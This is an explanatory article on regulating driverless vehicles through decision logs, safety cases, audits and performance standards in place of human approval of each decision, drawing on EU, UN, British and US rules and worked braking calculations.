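# Regulating autonomous systems through logs, audits and performance standards instead of human supervision of each decision

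## Supervising decisions and regulating systems

Regulators can control a machine that makes its own decisions in two broad ways. Under per-decision supervision, they require a person to approve each decision, or to watch and step in. Under indirect regulation, they regulate the system as a whole by setting the results it must achieve, requiring records of what it does, inspecting the company behind it and ordering changes when the records show a fault. Driverless cars are the clearest case of indirect regulation, since a car in traffic adjusts its steering and speed far more often than anyone could approve. Financial regulators have applied versions of this approach to automated trading since 2010, and the same choice now arises for AI agents, programs that buy things and make payments on someone's behalf.

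### Who is driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving, within stated conditions. This definition follows the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), under which European authorities approve driverless vehicles. The task includes steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

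The stated conditions, which the rules call the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the maker designed the system. The maker sets these limits, and the ADS must detect them on the road, including rain, fog and failing light. When it reaches a limit, it must bring the car to a safe stop and warn the operator, if there is one. A system that drives a taxi only in one district in dry weather can therefore be an ADS, but a motorway assistant that needs a watchful driver is not, even if it works across a continent.

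The usual vocabulary for these differences comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from 0 to 5. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, distinguishes the levels by what the person in the car has to do. At levels 0 to 2, that person drives and monitors the road throughout, even though a level 2 car handles both steering and speed. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, gives the rule of thumb "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". At level 3, the system drives, and the person must be available to take over when prompted. At level 4, the system drives within a limited service area and the people inside are passengers. Level 5 has no such limit. Only levels 3 to 5 count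 as an automated driving system (ADS).

A driving automation level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 4 in a car park. The level also describes the role that the design assigns to a person, regardless of what that person is doing. SAE International gives the example of a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control but is still the driver. A level 2 label is therefore evidence only that someone is supposed to be watching.

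### Three roles for a person

A person can oversee a machine as an approver, a watcher or a reviewer. An approver must agree before the machine acts. A watcher lets it act but can stop it. A reviewer reads the records afterwards and can change only what the machine does later. Approvers and watchers supervise each decision, while reviewers are part of indirect regulation.

Writers on AI use other names for these roles, and not always consistently. "Human in the loop" often means an approver and "human on the loop" a watcher. But *Human Agency and Oversight*, a page that reproduces definitions from the European Union's expert group on AI, defines "human in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which would include some watchers too. It adds that this is often "neither possible nor desirable". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) divides oversight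 by time instead. Synchronous overseers follow operations live and can intervene at once, whereas asynchronous overseers review logs or audits at intervals. In the study itself, tutors read transcripts of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers, which the paper counts as human oversight. A law that requires "human oversight" without defining it could therefore refer to quite different jobs.

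Approving each decision may involve very little judgement, even though it looks like the strictest of the three roles. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone who is prepared and in a position to monitor a system and, if necessary, intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Although the process requires their approval, a person who clicks "approve" for every decision without thinking does not meet this definition. Someone who sees a fault on a screen but has no time to act on it does not meet it either.

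Driving leaves little time for decisions. In 2022 the European Commission defined a car's operational functions, such as braking for an emerging hazard, as working over milliseconds, and its tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or overtaking, as working over seconds. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced both definitions with descriptions of what the functions do. This removed the timescales from the law but did not change how quickly cars brake.

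The European rules still give a human approver a limited role. An on-board or remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is at a standstill. An operator may also ask the ADS to stop the car in a safe place. The operator does not drive in either case, and the European Commission states that the remote operator "shall not drive" and that the ADS continues to perform the driving task.

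### Three kinds of rule, and the evidence for them

If no person checks each decision, regulators have to intervene at some other point. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. A design standard, which they call technology-based regulation, governs how the firm acts by prescribing equipment or steps. A performance standard governs the output by specifying the result and leaving the design to the firm. A management rule governs planning by requiring the firm to identify hazards, decide how to control them, monitor the controls and correct them when they fail.

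Coglianese and Lazer's example from food safety is close to the problem of the driverless car. American law kept inspectors in meat plants continuously to look at and smell the carcasses, a method known in the trade as "poke and sniff". Microbes are hard to detect that way, and faster production lines were putting new demands on inspectors' time. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore told meat and poultry firms to analyse the hazards at every stage of production, identify the points where they could control each one, set a limit for each point and keep extensive records. Firms need no prior approval for their plans, but officials can read the plans and records, take their own samples and later find a firm in violation. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that rules on management can work well where firms differ greatly and regulators find outputs hard to monitor, but they note that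 "good management" is an ambiguous requirement.

Europe's rules for driverless vehicles include design standards, performance standards and management rules. A design standard requires makers to let investigators read the stored data through a standard port. A performance standard requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. A management rule requires the maker to run a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding, assessing and correcting risks throughout the product's life. The first global rules for such vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, combine similar elements, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

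Each kind of rule needs evidence, which can come from decision logs, in-service monitoring and post-hoc audits. A decision log is a time-stamped record of what the system did, in what state and under which software version. In the vehicle rules, this log is called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). It is modelled on the flight recorder, the crash-resistant unit that investigators use to reconstruct the last part of an aircraft's flight. In-service monitoring collects wider data on how the system performs in use. After the system has acted, a post-hoc audit examines the system's records and the organisation that runs it.

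Before a vehicle goes on sale, its maker may also have to present a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing on the UN rules by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market, in place of a single pass mark. A safety case can cover situations that no one has written a test for, but whoever reviews it has more to judge.

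Who checks a vehicle's safety, and when, depends on the regime. Under type approval, which the European Union uses, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. The authority studies the maker's documents, audits its safety management and runs spot checks and tests. If satisfied, it accepts the remaining risk for the vehicle's entry into service, but the maker stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, makers test their own vehicles and declare that they meet the federal standards, as NHTSA explains, and the agency checks afterwards. Self-certification works only as well as those standards, and there were none for the act of driving.

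### A vehicle that is also a driver

Road law used to treat vehicles and drivers separately, requiring vehicles to meet technical standards and drivers to hold a licence. In the United States, the federal and state governments also divide these responsibilities. NHTSA's voluntary 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, kept vehicle design and performance for the federal agency and left the human driver and vehicle operation to the states.

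London and Danks wrote in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that an ADS would need to be "licensed" as both a vehicle and a driver. A vehicle standard sets a tolerance for a function, such as braking, in a well-defined setting. A driving test covers the rules of the road and a simple course, and the examiner assumes that a person who passes can handle whatever else happens on the road. That assumption is reasonable for people, but an examiner does not have the same grounds for making it about software.

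Under the old division, drivers also did a job that nobody had written down. They judged whether the road and traffic suited cruise control before switching it on, and kept judging while it was on. In an ADS, the machine takes over that judgement. London and Danks doubt that regulators can write a performance standard for it at all, because such standards presuppose a known context, and here the machine has to recognise the context. The European rules partly meet this objection. They confine each ADS to its operating conditions, list traffic situations it must handle, and require the maker to identify others that are reasonably foreseeable. This narrows the range of contexts but still relies on the maker to foresee the right ones.

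The lack of a performance standard for automated cars was already visible in California in 2014. In *Something Interesting in California's New Automated Vehicle Testing Rule*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes an exchange in the papers behind the state's first rule for testing these cars on public roads. A commenter objected that the rule did not say how safe a vehicle must be. The state's motor vehicle department replied that its rule was consistent with the federal scheme, which relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. The authority that licenses drivers thus deferred to the federal regime for vehicles, while California and other states were inviting the federal agency to write the missing performance standards. Smith suggested a stopgap, to which he was "by no means committed", in which developers would publish safety arguments for the public and independent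 reviewers to examine. The safety case in today's rules is similar, though an authority may be the only outsider who reads it.

### One journey, one hard braking

Suppose that a level 4 taxi is carrying one passenger, belted in, across a European city on a dry afternoon. It is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian in plain view steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead, or 1.8 seconds away at that speed. The taxi brakes hard, stops about five metres short of the pedestrian, waits and drives on.

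The performance standard comes into play long before that afternoon, when the maker and the approval authority test the vehicle type. For people who step into the car's path, the European Commission sets a threshold in seconds before impact. If the car has more time than this, it must avoid the collision:

$$T = \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here *v* is the car's speed (13.9 metres per second), *β* its full braking (6 m/s²), *ρ* the time it needs to begin braking (0.1 seconds) and *τ* the time it then needs to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). The sum is 1.41 seconds, or 19.5 metres of road. The taxi had 1.8 seconds, so the standard required it to miss the pedestrian, and it did. If a parked van had hidden the pedestrian, the standard would have required only that the taxi cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. These parameters are defaults, and a maker may use others if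 it documents its reasons and supports them with data from vehicles in service. The same rules also suggest another type of standard, an indicative rate of one death per ten million hours of operation, which no single journey can meet or breach.

A human approver would not have helped here. The Commission assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for other drivers who may have to slow down when an ADS turns into their path. That figure was not measured on remote supervisors, but it is adequate for a rough comparison. If a person had taken that long to approve the braking, the taxi would have travelled almost 21 metres, which is more than its whole stopping distance, and would have had four metres left in which to stop.

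A watcher in a control room might see the braking on a video feed, but only at about the time when it was too late to intervene. If the watcher was looking at another car, the rules would not require the taxi to alert them, because it had not collided with anything, malfunctioned or left its operating conditions. The remote operator has more to do once a car has stopped. The passenger can call the operator from inside the car, and after a crash the operator may be the one who confirms that the vehicle is fit to continue.

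The automated driving system (ADS) adds two entries to the decision log, one when the emergency manoeuvre starts and one when it ends. Each gives the date, time, position, software version and, where appropriate, a reason. The clock need only be accurate to within one second, and the whole stop took about two and a half seconds, so the entries show where and when the car braked much more reliably than how quickly it braked. The ADS also makes these entries only if it recognises an emergency, so it would have logged neither if it had failed to notice the pedestrian and passed a hand's breadth away.

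If a self-driving car brakes hard at a crossing, an auditor will probably learn of it months later, if at all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes compliance officers and regulators as working from reports, audit findings and notices of harm, either on a schedule or after a serious incident. A stop that hurt nobody is not a serious incident, so it would come up only in a scheduled review, among a great many others. The auditor can look for a pattern, such as a fleet that began to brake harder at one crossing after a software update. The remedy then applies to every car that runs the software, including those that have not yet reached the crossing.

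## The case for judging the system as a whole

The cars in a driverless taxi fleet in effect share one driver, the software that controls them. The main argument for indirect regulation is that a regulator can examine that software once and thoroughly. Supporters add that nobody could check every decision anyway, and that makers will build better systems if the law sets the required result and lets them choose how to achieve it.

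Emergency braking happens too fast for a person to approve it, and even slower decisions, such as when to change lane, are hard to supervise individually because there are so many. If 1,000 taxis each drive ten hours a day and make one such decision every five seconds, they make 7.2 million decisions a day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each decision, for eight hours without a break, would get through 2,880, so the company would need 2,500 reviewers. Driving the taxis would take only 1,250 people working the same hours. These figures are invented, but supervision takes more labour than driving whenever judging a decision takes longer than the gap between decisions. Auditing a sample of the records avoids that labour but leaves most of them unexamined.

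Pooled evidence lets a regulator learn about many vehicles at once. A driving test covers only the person who passes it, but an hour driven by one taxi is evidence about every taxi with the same software and sensors in the same operating conditions. The imaginary fleet drives 10,000 hours a day, which would take someone who drives an hour a day about 27 years. The European Commission relies on pooled evidence when it requires in-service monitoring.

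However, the vehicles in a fleet share faults as well as evidence. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo, the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. A human driver with the same blind spot would have been a danger in only one car. Pooled evidence is therefore an advantage only if someone collects it and acts on it quickly.

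In the same article, Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, argued for freedom of design, using brake pedals as his example. For vehicles that no human will ever operate, he said, the agency wants to "establish those same performance requirements but get rid of the design-restricting elements". A car would still have to brake as well as current rules require, but it would not need a pedal. Braking is easy to regulate this way because engineers have long known how to measure it. Driving as a whole is harder to measure, and the new UN rules are the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate it by results.

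### One set of requirements under two treaties

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted its rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains how they differ. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among places that use type approval, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to turn it into national law. The technical content is largely the same, and both versions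 cover systems from level 3 upwards.

UNECE's case for the rules concerns trade as much as safety. It told UN News that preventing "fragmented national approaches" would bring clarity for manufacturers and confidence for consumers. OICA and CLEPA, the trade bodies for carmakers and parts suppliers, praised the rules for leaving room for innovation, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks these UN texts. OICA and another industry group, the American Automotive Policy Council, were two of the four secretaries of the working group that drafted the rules. Industry's involvement is unsurprising because it knows the technology best, but it also has an obvious interest in flexible rules.

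Twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Russia and the United States, voted for GTR 26, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that Regulation 185 was still a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, which is later than announcements suggested. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), an article from a European transport technology partnership, gave late July 2026 as the date of entry into force.

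### What a maker has to show

A maker must first show that it is a competent organisation. It must run a safety management system with periodic, independent internal and external audits, according to Sidley's briefing on the draft. Sandhu and colleagues add that these duties extend to suppliers, software developers and service providers. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs says the authority should check that a firm's safety policy sets out principles and objectives, recognises the risks of the work and describes who governs safety. The authority should also look for evidence of commitment and an account of how the firm engages its staff in a culture of safety.

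An auditor can check most of this on paper. Some proposed edits to the guidance, with the stated aim of streamlining the text, would move the audit further toward paper checks. One edit replaces a reference to ensuring "effective communication channels" with a reference only to their existence. Another replaces the expectation that the firm actively develop competence through structured training with a question about training plans. But a firm can have channels that nobody uses and a plan that nobody follows, and an auditor who checks only that they exist will find nothing wrong. Coglianese and Lazer saw this difficulty in making "good management" a legal requirement.

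The maker must then present a safety case for the system itself. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide to the drafts, divides this case into claims, arguments and supporting evidence. In an invented example, the maker of a self-driving taxi claims that, in its district and at up to 50 km/h, the car poses no unreasonable risk to people who step out from between parked vans. It argues that the car slows down wherever parked vehicles hide the pavement, detects a person soon enough and can stop from the reduced speed. Its evidence is simulated runs, track tests with dummies, and records of how fast the car approaches parked vans on real streets. A reviewer can challenge any of these links, for example by asking whether the simulated pedestrians included small children or whether the car also slows down at dusk.

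The reviewer is the type-approval authority under Regulation 185, but may be an assessor the country designates under GTR 26. The reviewer has to decide what "unreasonable risk" means. In 2022 the European Commission defined it, for its own rules, as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. It let the manufacturer set the acceptance criteria, which determine the testing targets, taking account of accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art. The manufacturer therefore proposes both the criteria and the evidence of meeting them, and the authority has to be willing to reject either.

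The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, stresses that no single method is enough. A simulator can replay a near-collision thousands of times with small changes, but only as accurately as it models rain, sensors and people. A track allows tests with real tyres and sensors, but engineers arrange everything that happens on it. Public roads expose the system to situations nobody planned, but dangerous ones are rare and testers can't produce them on demand.

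Simulation is the cheapest of these methods and the easiest to get wrong, so the drafters required makers to show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand the tools' limits. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests, as Sidley notes. They also audit the maker's analysis of traffic scenarios to check whether it covers the conditions a reasonable person would foresee. For example, the European Commission's 2022 rules include ordinary traffic, failures of the car's own parts, and rare or extreme conditions such as low sun that dazzles a camera.

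Once the cars are on the road, the maker has to monitor them, keep the decision log (DSSAD) and report serious events. It must also be able to shut down an automated driving system (ADS) remotely and keep it off until someone restores its authorisation.

### The competent and careful driver

Both UN texts require an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". That standard is higher than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Accident registers don't record careful drivers separately, so someone has to construct a baseline for them.

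GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for comparing an automated driving system (ADS) with a careful driver. The proposal treats the careful driver as a general concept, independent of any technology. Makers would explain how they define and apply it, using one or more approaches, with none presumed better than the others. The proposal mentions approaches based on a reference driver or on behaviour. Roughly, in the first, the maker models a driver with a given reaction time and braking strength, puts the model into the same situation as the ADS and compares the outcomes. In the second, the maker lists what a good driver does, such as slowing down beside a stopped bus, and checks that the ADS does the same.

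A human benchmark applies even to situations that nobody has listed, because one can always ask what a careful driver would have done. This partly answers London and Danks, who doubted that anyone could write a performance standard for a machine that has to recognise its own context. But what a careful driver would have done remains a matter of opinion until someone builds the model or draws up the list, and the maker does both. Two firms could therefore each show that their vehicles match the careful driver while measuring quite different things. The proposal also allows for national differences, so a careful driver in Japan need not be the same as one in Norway.

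The requirements for driving are similarly broad. Sidley quotes several from the draft, including "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and a duty to detect and respond to whatever is relevant to driving. None of these contains a number, so a good deal depends on how their terms are defined. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting left the matter for the working group's next session. Nobody suggested that cars should ignore animals such as deer, and the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists.

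### No learning on the road

Sandhu and colleagues describe the UN rules as prohibiting self-modifying AI, but their more precise wording is that the framework "assumes" an automated driving system will not learn inside the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. Much of the case for indirect regulation depends on this assumption, which is weaker than a prohibition.

If every taxi adjusted its driving to its own experience, a fleet of 1,000 would be running 1,000 slightly different driving systems within weeks. The safety case would not describe any of them exactly. An hour driven by one taxi would be weaker evidence about the others, and an auditor who found a fault in one could not be sure that the rest shared it, so the regulator would have to go back to examining each one separately.

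Makers can still learn from their fleets. They can collect data, retrain the system in the laboratory and send out a new version, which then drives every car in the same way. Earlier guidance on AI from the same UN forum, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, recommended that software updates should not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. Someone must then decide which changes are significant. This process also slows correction. If a car misreads a new kind of road sign, every car in the fleet will keep misreading it until the maker has prepared an update and, if the change is significant, obtained approval for it.

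### Why the drafters relied less on pass marks

Japan's representative, a co-chair of the working group, told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts on automated driving rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

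The European Commission gave the main technical reason for judging the system as a whole in 2022. Because automated driving systems are so complex, it wrote, performance requirements and tests need to be supplemented with documents in which the maker shows that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. Any test covers only a few of the many situations a car could face. A car that stops for a pedestrian at 40 km/h might not stop for someone pushing a bicycle at 45 km/h. Once a regulator publishes a test, makers also have a strong incentive to prepare for that test in particular.

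Some requirements are almost impossible to test from outside. If an ADS cannot avoid endangering someone, the European rules forbid it to weigh lives according to personal characteristics. A few staged emergencies would not reveal whether it does so, so an assessor has to find out how the designers built the system to make such choices.

Diplomacy probably mattered too, because the same text had to work for countries that approve vehicles before sale and for countries where makers certify their own. OICA's representative praised the drafts for bridging the two. Governments can agree more easily that a car should not cause collisions than on how many metres it needs to avoid one. Numerical requirements may come later. The forum extended the working group's mandate by three years, and the group plans at least two rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. The FIA, the international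 federation of motoring organisations, cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules begin an evolving framework and do not definitively validate the technology.

### What a numerical test adds

The European Union's own rules show what a number can do. Suppose that another vehicle cuts in ahead of the taxi. The time to collision is the time left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed. The ADS must avoid the collision if that time is longer than

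$$T = \frac{v}{2b} + r + \frac{t}{2}$$

This is the same calculation as for a pedestrian in plain view, with the same values for full braking (*b*), the delay before braking begins (*r*) and the time to reach full braking (*t*). But *v* is now the closing speed, the difference between the two vehicles' speeds.

Multiplying each term by *v* turns the times into distances and shows where the formula comes from. The car travels *vr* before braking begins and *v*²/(2*b*) under full braking. If the braking builds up evenly over a time *t*, it adds about as much distance as waiting for *t*/2 and then braking fully, which gives *vt*/2. With these values, this approximation overstates the distance by only about two centimetres.

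If the taxi is travelling at 60 km/h and a van pulls in at 50 km/h, the closing speed is 10 km/h and the threshold is 0.48 seconds, or a gap of 1.3 metres. If the van has barely begun to move, the closing speed is nearly 60 km/h and the threshold rises to about 1.64 seconds, or 27 metres. If the gap is longer than the threshold, the taxi must avoid hitting the van. The manufacturer and the assessor can do the same calculation and get the same answer, whereas they might judge the same safety case differently.

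The formula can also be stricter than a human benchmark. If it used the 1.5-second reaction time that the Commission assumes for human drivers instead of the machine's 0.1 seconds, the threshold at a closing speed of 60 km/h would be 3.04 seconds. So when the van leaves a gap of two seconds, the machine must avoid a crash that such a driver could not avoid by braking. An alert driver might well react in less than 1.5 seconds, but hardly in 0.1 seconds.

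However, the result depends on the values used. On a wet road where full braking reached only 3 m/s², the threshold at 60 km/h would be 3.03 seconds, so the rule would excuse many collisions that it forbids on a dry road. Makers may justify other values, so the assessor has to judge an argument here too, though a much narrower one. The formula also applies to only one manoeuvre and does not cover situations such as a construction zone or a stopped school bus.

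The European combination of numerical requirements and a safety case therefore seems stronger than either alone. Where engineers can define a situation precisely, a numerical requirement determines whether the system passes and leaves the maker little room to choose a standard that suits it. The safety case covers situations that nobody has reduced to a formula. GTR 26 has only the safety case, unless a country adds numerical requirements when it writes the rules into national law.

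### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines self-driving partly by the absence of a human supervisor. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is controlling it, or monitoring it and its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel this way to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

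The Act leaves the meaning of "acceptably" to a statement of safety principles, which ministers must write with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better with them than without them. The first aim is close to the UN benchmark. The second concerns overall road safety, so a fleet could achieve one aim without the other. If cheap driverless rides drew people off trains and put many more cars on the road, the number of crashes could rise even if each car drove more safely than a careful person. No maker's safety case could establish that the second aim will be met, because that depends on how many vehicles other firms deploy and on how people travelled before.

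Gardner expects international standards such as the UN rules to shape Britain's technical requirements at the approval stage, and the Act to add its own authorisation, licensing and supervision of vehicles in use. In July 2026, much of that still depended on secondary legislation.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told a meeting in January 2026 that the country's corresponding regulation builds on the UN's draft GTR and adds "more detailed provisions" to fit the national system. Under the 1998 agreement, a global regulation sets a baseline that governments may exceed, so a country can adopt the safety case and still add stricter tests.

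### The United States

The United States voted for GTR 26 but still has no federal safety standard for how an ADS drives. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for public comment on the draft, NHTSA explained that each country voting in favour is expected to begin the process of adopting some or all of the text. A country that concludes it cannot do so gives the reason in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own regulations.

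The obstacle is partly legal. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and "free from unreasonable risk" is neither. Morrison wants standards under which a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they have to be able to tell whether a vehicle complies. Much of a safety case's value comes from having a sceptical reader who can reject it, and American law provides no such reader before the vehicle is sold.

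NHTSA has been working towards its own standard for years. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for comment on a way to "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of an ADS while leaving room for innovation. Its *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* later proposed a voluntary scheme of evaluation and oversight. NHTSA now plans to identify "behavioral competencies", the things an ADS must be able to do in traffic, and to assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. It also wants measures that predict and track the safety results of each competency.

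The agency scheduled the first step, a notice asking for public comment, for October 2026. A proposal appeared that month, but Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, describes it as covering equipment for vehicles that only an ADS can drive. That leaves the requirements for driving behaviour unresolved. Morrison hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Even if the notice had appeared on time, the agency would still have to propose a rule, take comments on it and issue a final version.

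Recent incidents suggest what the tests might include. Besides the construction zones, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and Morrison has told companies to keep their vehicles out of the way of emergency crews. A test for a stopped school bus would not be hard to write. But regulators are thinking about these competencies because cars have already failed at them on public roads, and a list built this way will always leave out failures that haven't happened yet. The UN drafters address this by requiring manufacturers to search for such failures in advance, which NHTSA's tests alone would not do.

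Congress may also change the agency's powers. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over vehicles with an ADS. The bill also aims to replace the current mix of state rules with a clearer federal framework. It had not become law when Sidley described it in March.

Canada may be the first country to find out whether a safety case can work without type approval. Canadian manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as American ones do, but the government intends to base national rules on GTR 26. In a consultation that closed in May 2026, *United Nations Global Technical Regulation automated driving systems*, Transport Canada asked whether safety management, the safety case and monitoring are an effective way to regulate these systems, and whether GTR 26 conflicts with existing Canadian law. If Canada keeps self-certification,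 it will have to decide who reads the safety case and whether they do so before the car is on the road.

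## What the logs record and who receives them

Once a driverless car is in service, regulators have to rely on the car's records and its maker's reports to learn how it behaved. The decision log stays in the car until someone with a legal right to it retrieves it. The maker sends its reports to the authorities on a fixed timetable, and the yearly ones consist largely of totals. A crash investigator therefore works from different evidence than a fleet auditor.

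### What the car writes down

The European Commission's 2022 rules list 17 occurrences that the decision log (DSSAD) must record while the automated driving system (ADS) is active. Twelve of them concern the state of the system:

- the ADS switching on or off
- a request from the car to the remote operator, or from the operator to the car
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a detected collision, or a signal that triggers the car's crash recorder
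- the start of a controlled stop, and the car coming safely to rest
- a failure of the ADS or of the vehicle

The other five concern lane changes and deliberate lane crossings. The car has to keep most of these entries only if they fall within the 30 seconds before an emergency, a collision, an abandoned lane change or a crash-recorder trigger, so it does not have to keep a record of an ordinary lane change. The European Commission's March 2026 amendments did not change the list.

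Each entry records the type of occurrence, any reason for it, the time, the place and the software version. If several entries share a timestamp, the log must still show their order. The log does not have to include the car's speed, its steering or anything its sensors detected.

A footnote recommends, but does not require, room for 2,500 timestamps, which corresponds to six months of use at about 14 a day. A taxi that often requests help from its remote operator might record 50 a day and fill that space in 50 days. When the storage is full, new entries replace the oldest, unless the law requires the older data to remain available for longer. The maker must document the storage capacity.

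The log also has to survive a crash. In cars and vans, investigators must be able to read it after an impact as severe as those in the standard front and side crash tests, even if the main power supply has failed. For buses and lorries, the maker can instead put the storage device through a shock test and mount it where the vehicle's structure protects it. The UN working group on these recorders had not decided whether to require fire-resistant storage when it met in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

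The European rules require only that the log have "adequate protection against manipulation", such as erasure. They give an anti-tampering design as an example but don't prescribe a method, such as a digital signature on each entry. The maker designs both the log and its protection, so the requirement is probably more useful for stopping a vehicle owner from altering the log than for stopping the maker.

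### The crash recorder in ordinary cars

Many ordinary cars carry an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. It typically saves this data when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag fires. These triggers work for collisions with cars and walls, but a cyclist is too light to set them off reliably.

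Suppose a 1,800 kg car travelling at 40 km/h hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. If the two move on together after the impact, the car loses about 5 per cent of its speed, or 1.9 km/h. Braking hard at the same moment would take off another 3 km/h or so within the 150 milliseconds, and the total would still be well below the threshold. The recorder could therefore save nothing even if the cyclist was badly hurt.

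Regulators are working on this gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* describes a 2026 proposal to extend the UN rules for these recorders to collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. A later version would also require recorders to save data when the car's automatic emergency braking signals the car to stop. But GlobalAutoRegs reports that countries would have to keep accepting approvals under the older rules until September 2033, so recorders with the gap will be on the road for a long time.

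The European decision log partly fills this gap because it records a "detected collision" as a separate entry, independently of the crash recorder, though the car must still detect the collision. If the crash recorder does trigger, an investigator can combine its data with the log's entries for the preceding 30 seconds to see the car's speed alongside the state of the ADS.

### Detailed recording around an event

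Under the 2026 UN rules, the log also includes time-series data, which record the car's operation moment by moment. A triggering event starts this recording, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary by the British transport research company TRL. Investigators can use the data to reconstruct an incident and compare what the system did with what it should have done.

In April 2026 the working group on recorders agreed to require visual images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In February it had approved definitions for detected objects. A record of those objects can show whether the software detected a cyclist, which the European list of occurrences cannot.

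It was harder to agree on what should count as a triggering event. Recording only collisions would leave out near misses, which are far more common and from which a regulator could learn before anyone is hurt. Britain submitted a paper on near misses in January 2025, and that November the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision. The list of papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* includes a position on the idea from the trade bodies OICA and CLEPA and advice on thresholds from SAE International.

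A threshold is difficult to choose because ordinary driving produces short times to collision too. If a car brakes steadily at a rate *a* and stops a distance *s* short of a person on a crossing, the lowest time to collision on the way is

$$T_{min} = \sqrt{\frac{2s}{a}}$$

When a car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², and stops two metres short, its time to collision falls to 1.41 seconds. The taxi that made an emergency stop from 50 km/h in the earlier example braked three times as hard and stopped about five and a half metres short, so its time to collision fell to 1.35 seconds. A threshold low enough to exclude the routine stop would barely include the emergency. Adding a second condition, such as how hard the car is braking, would easily separate these two cases, but it would miss a car that passed close to someone without braking.

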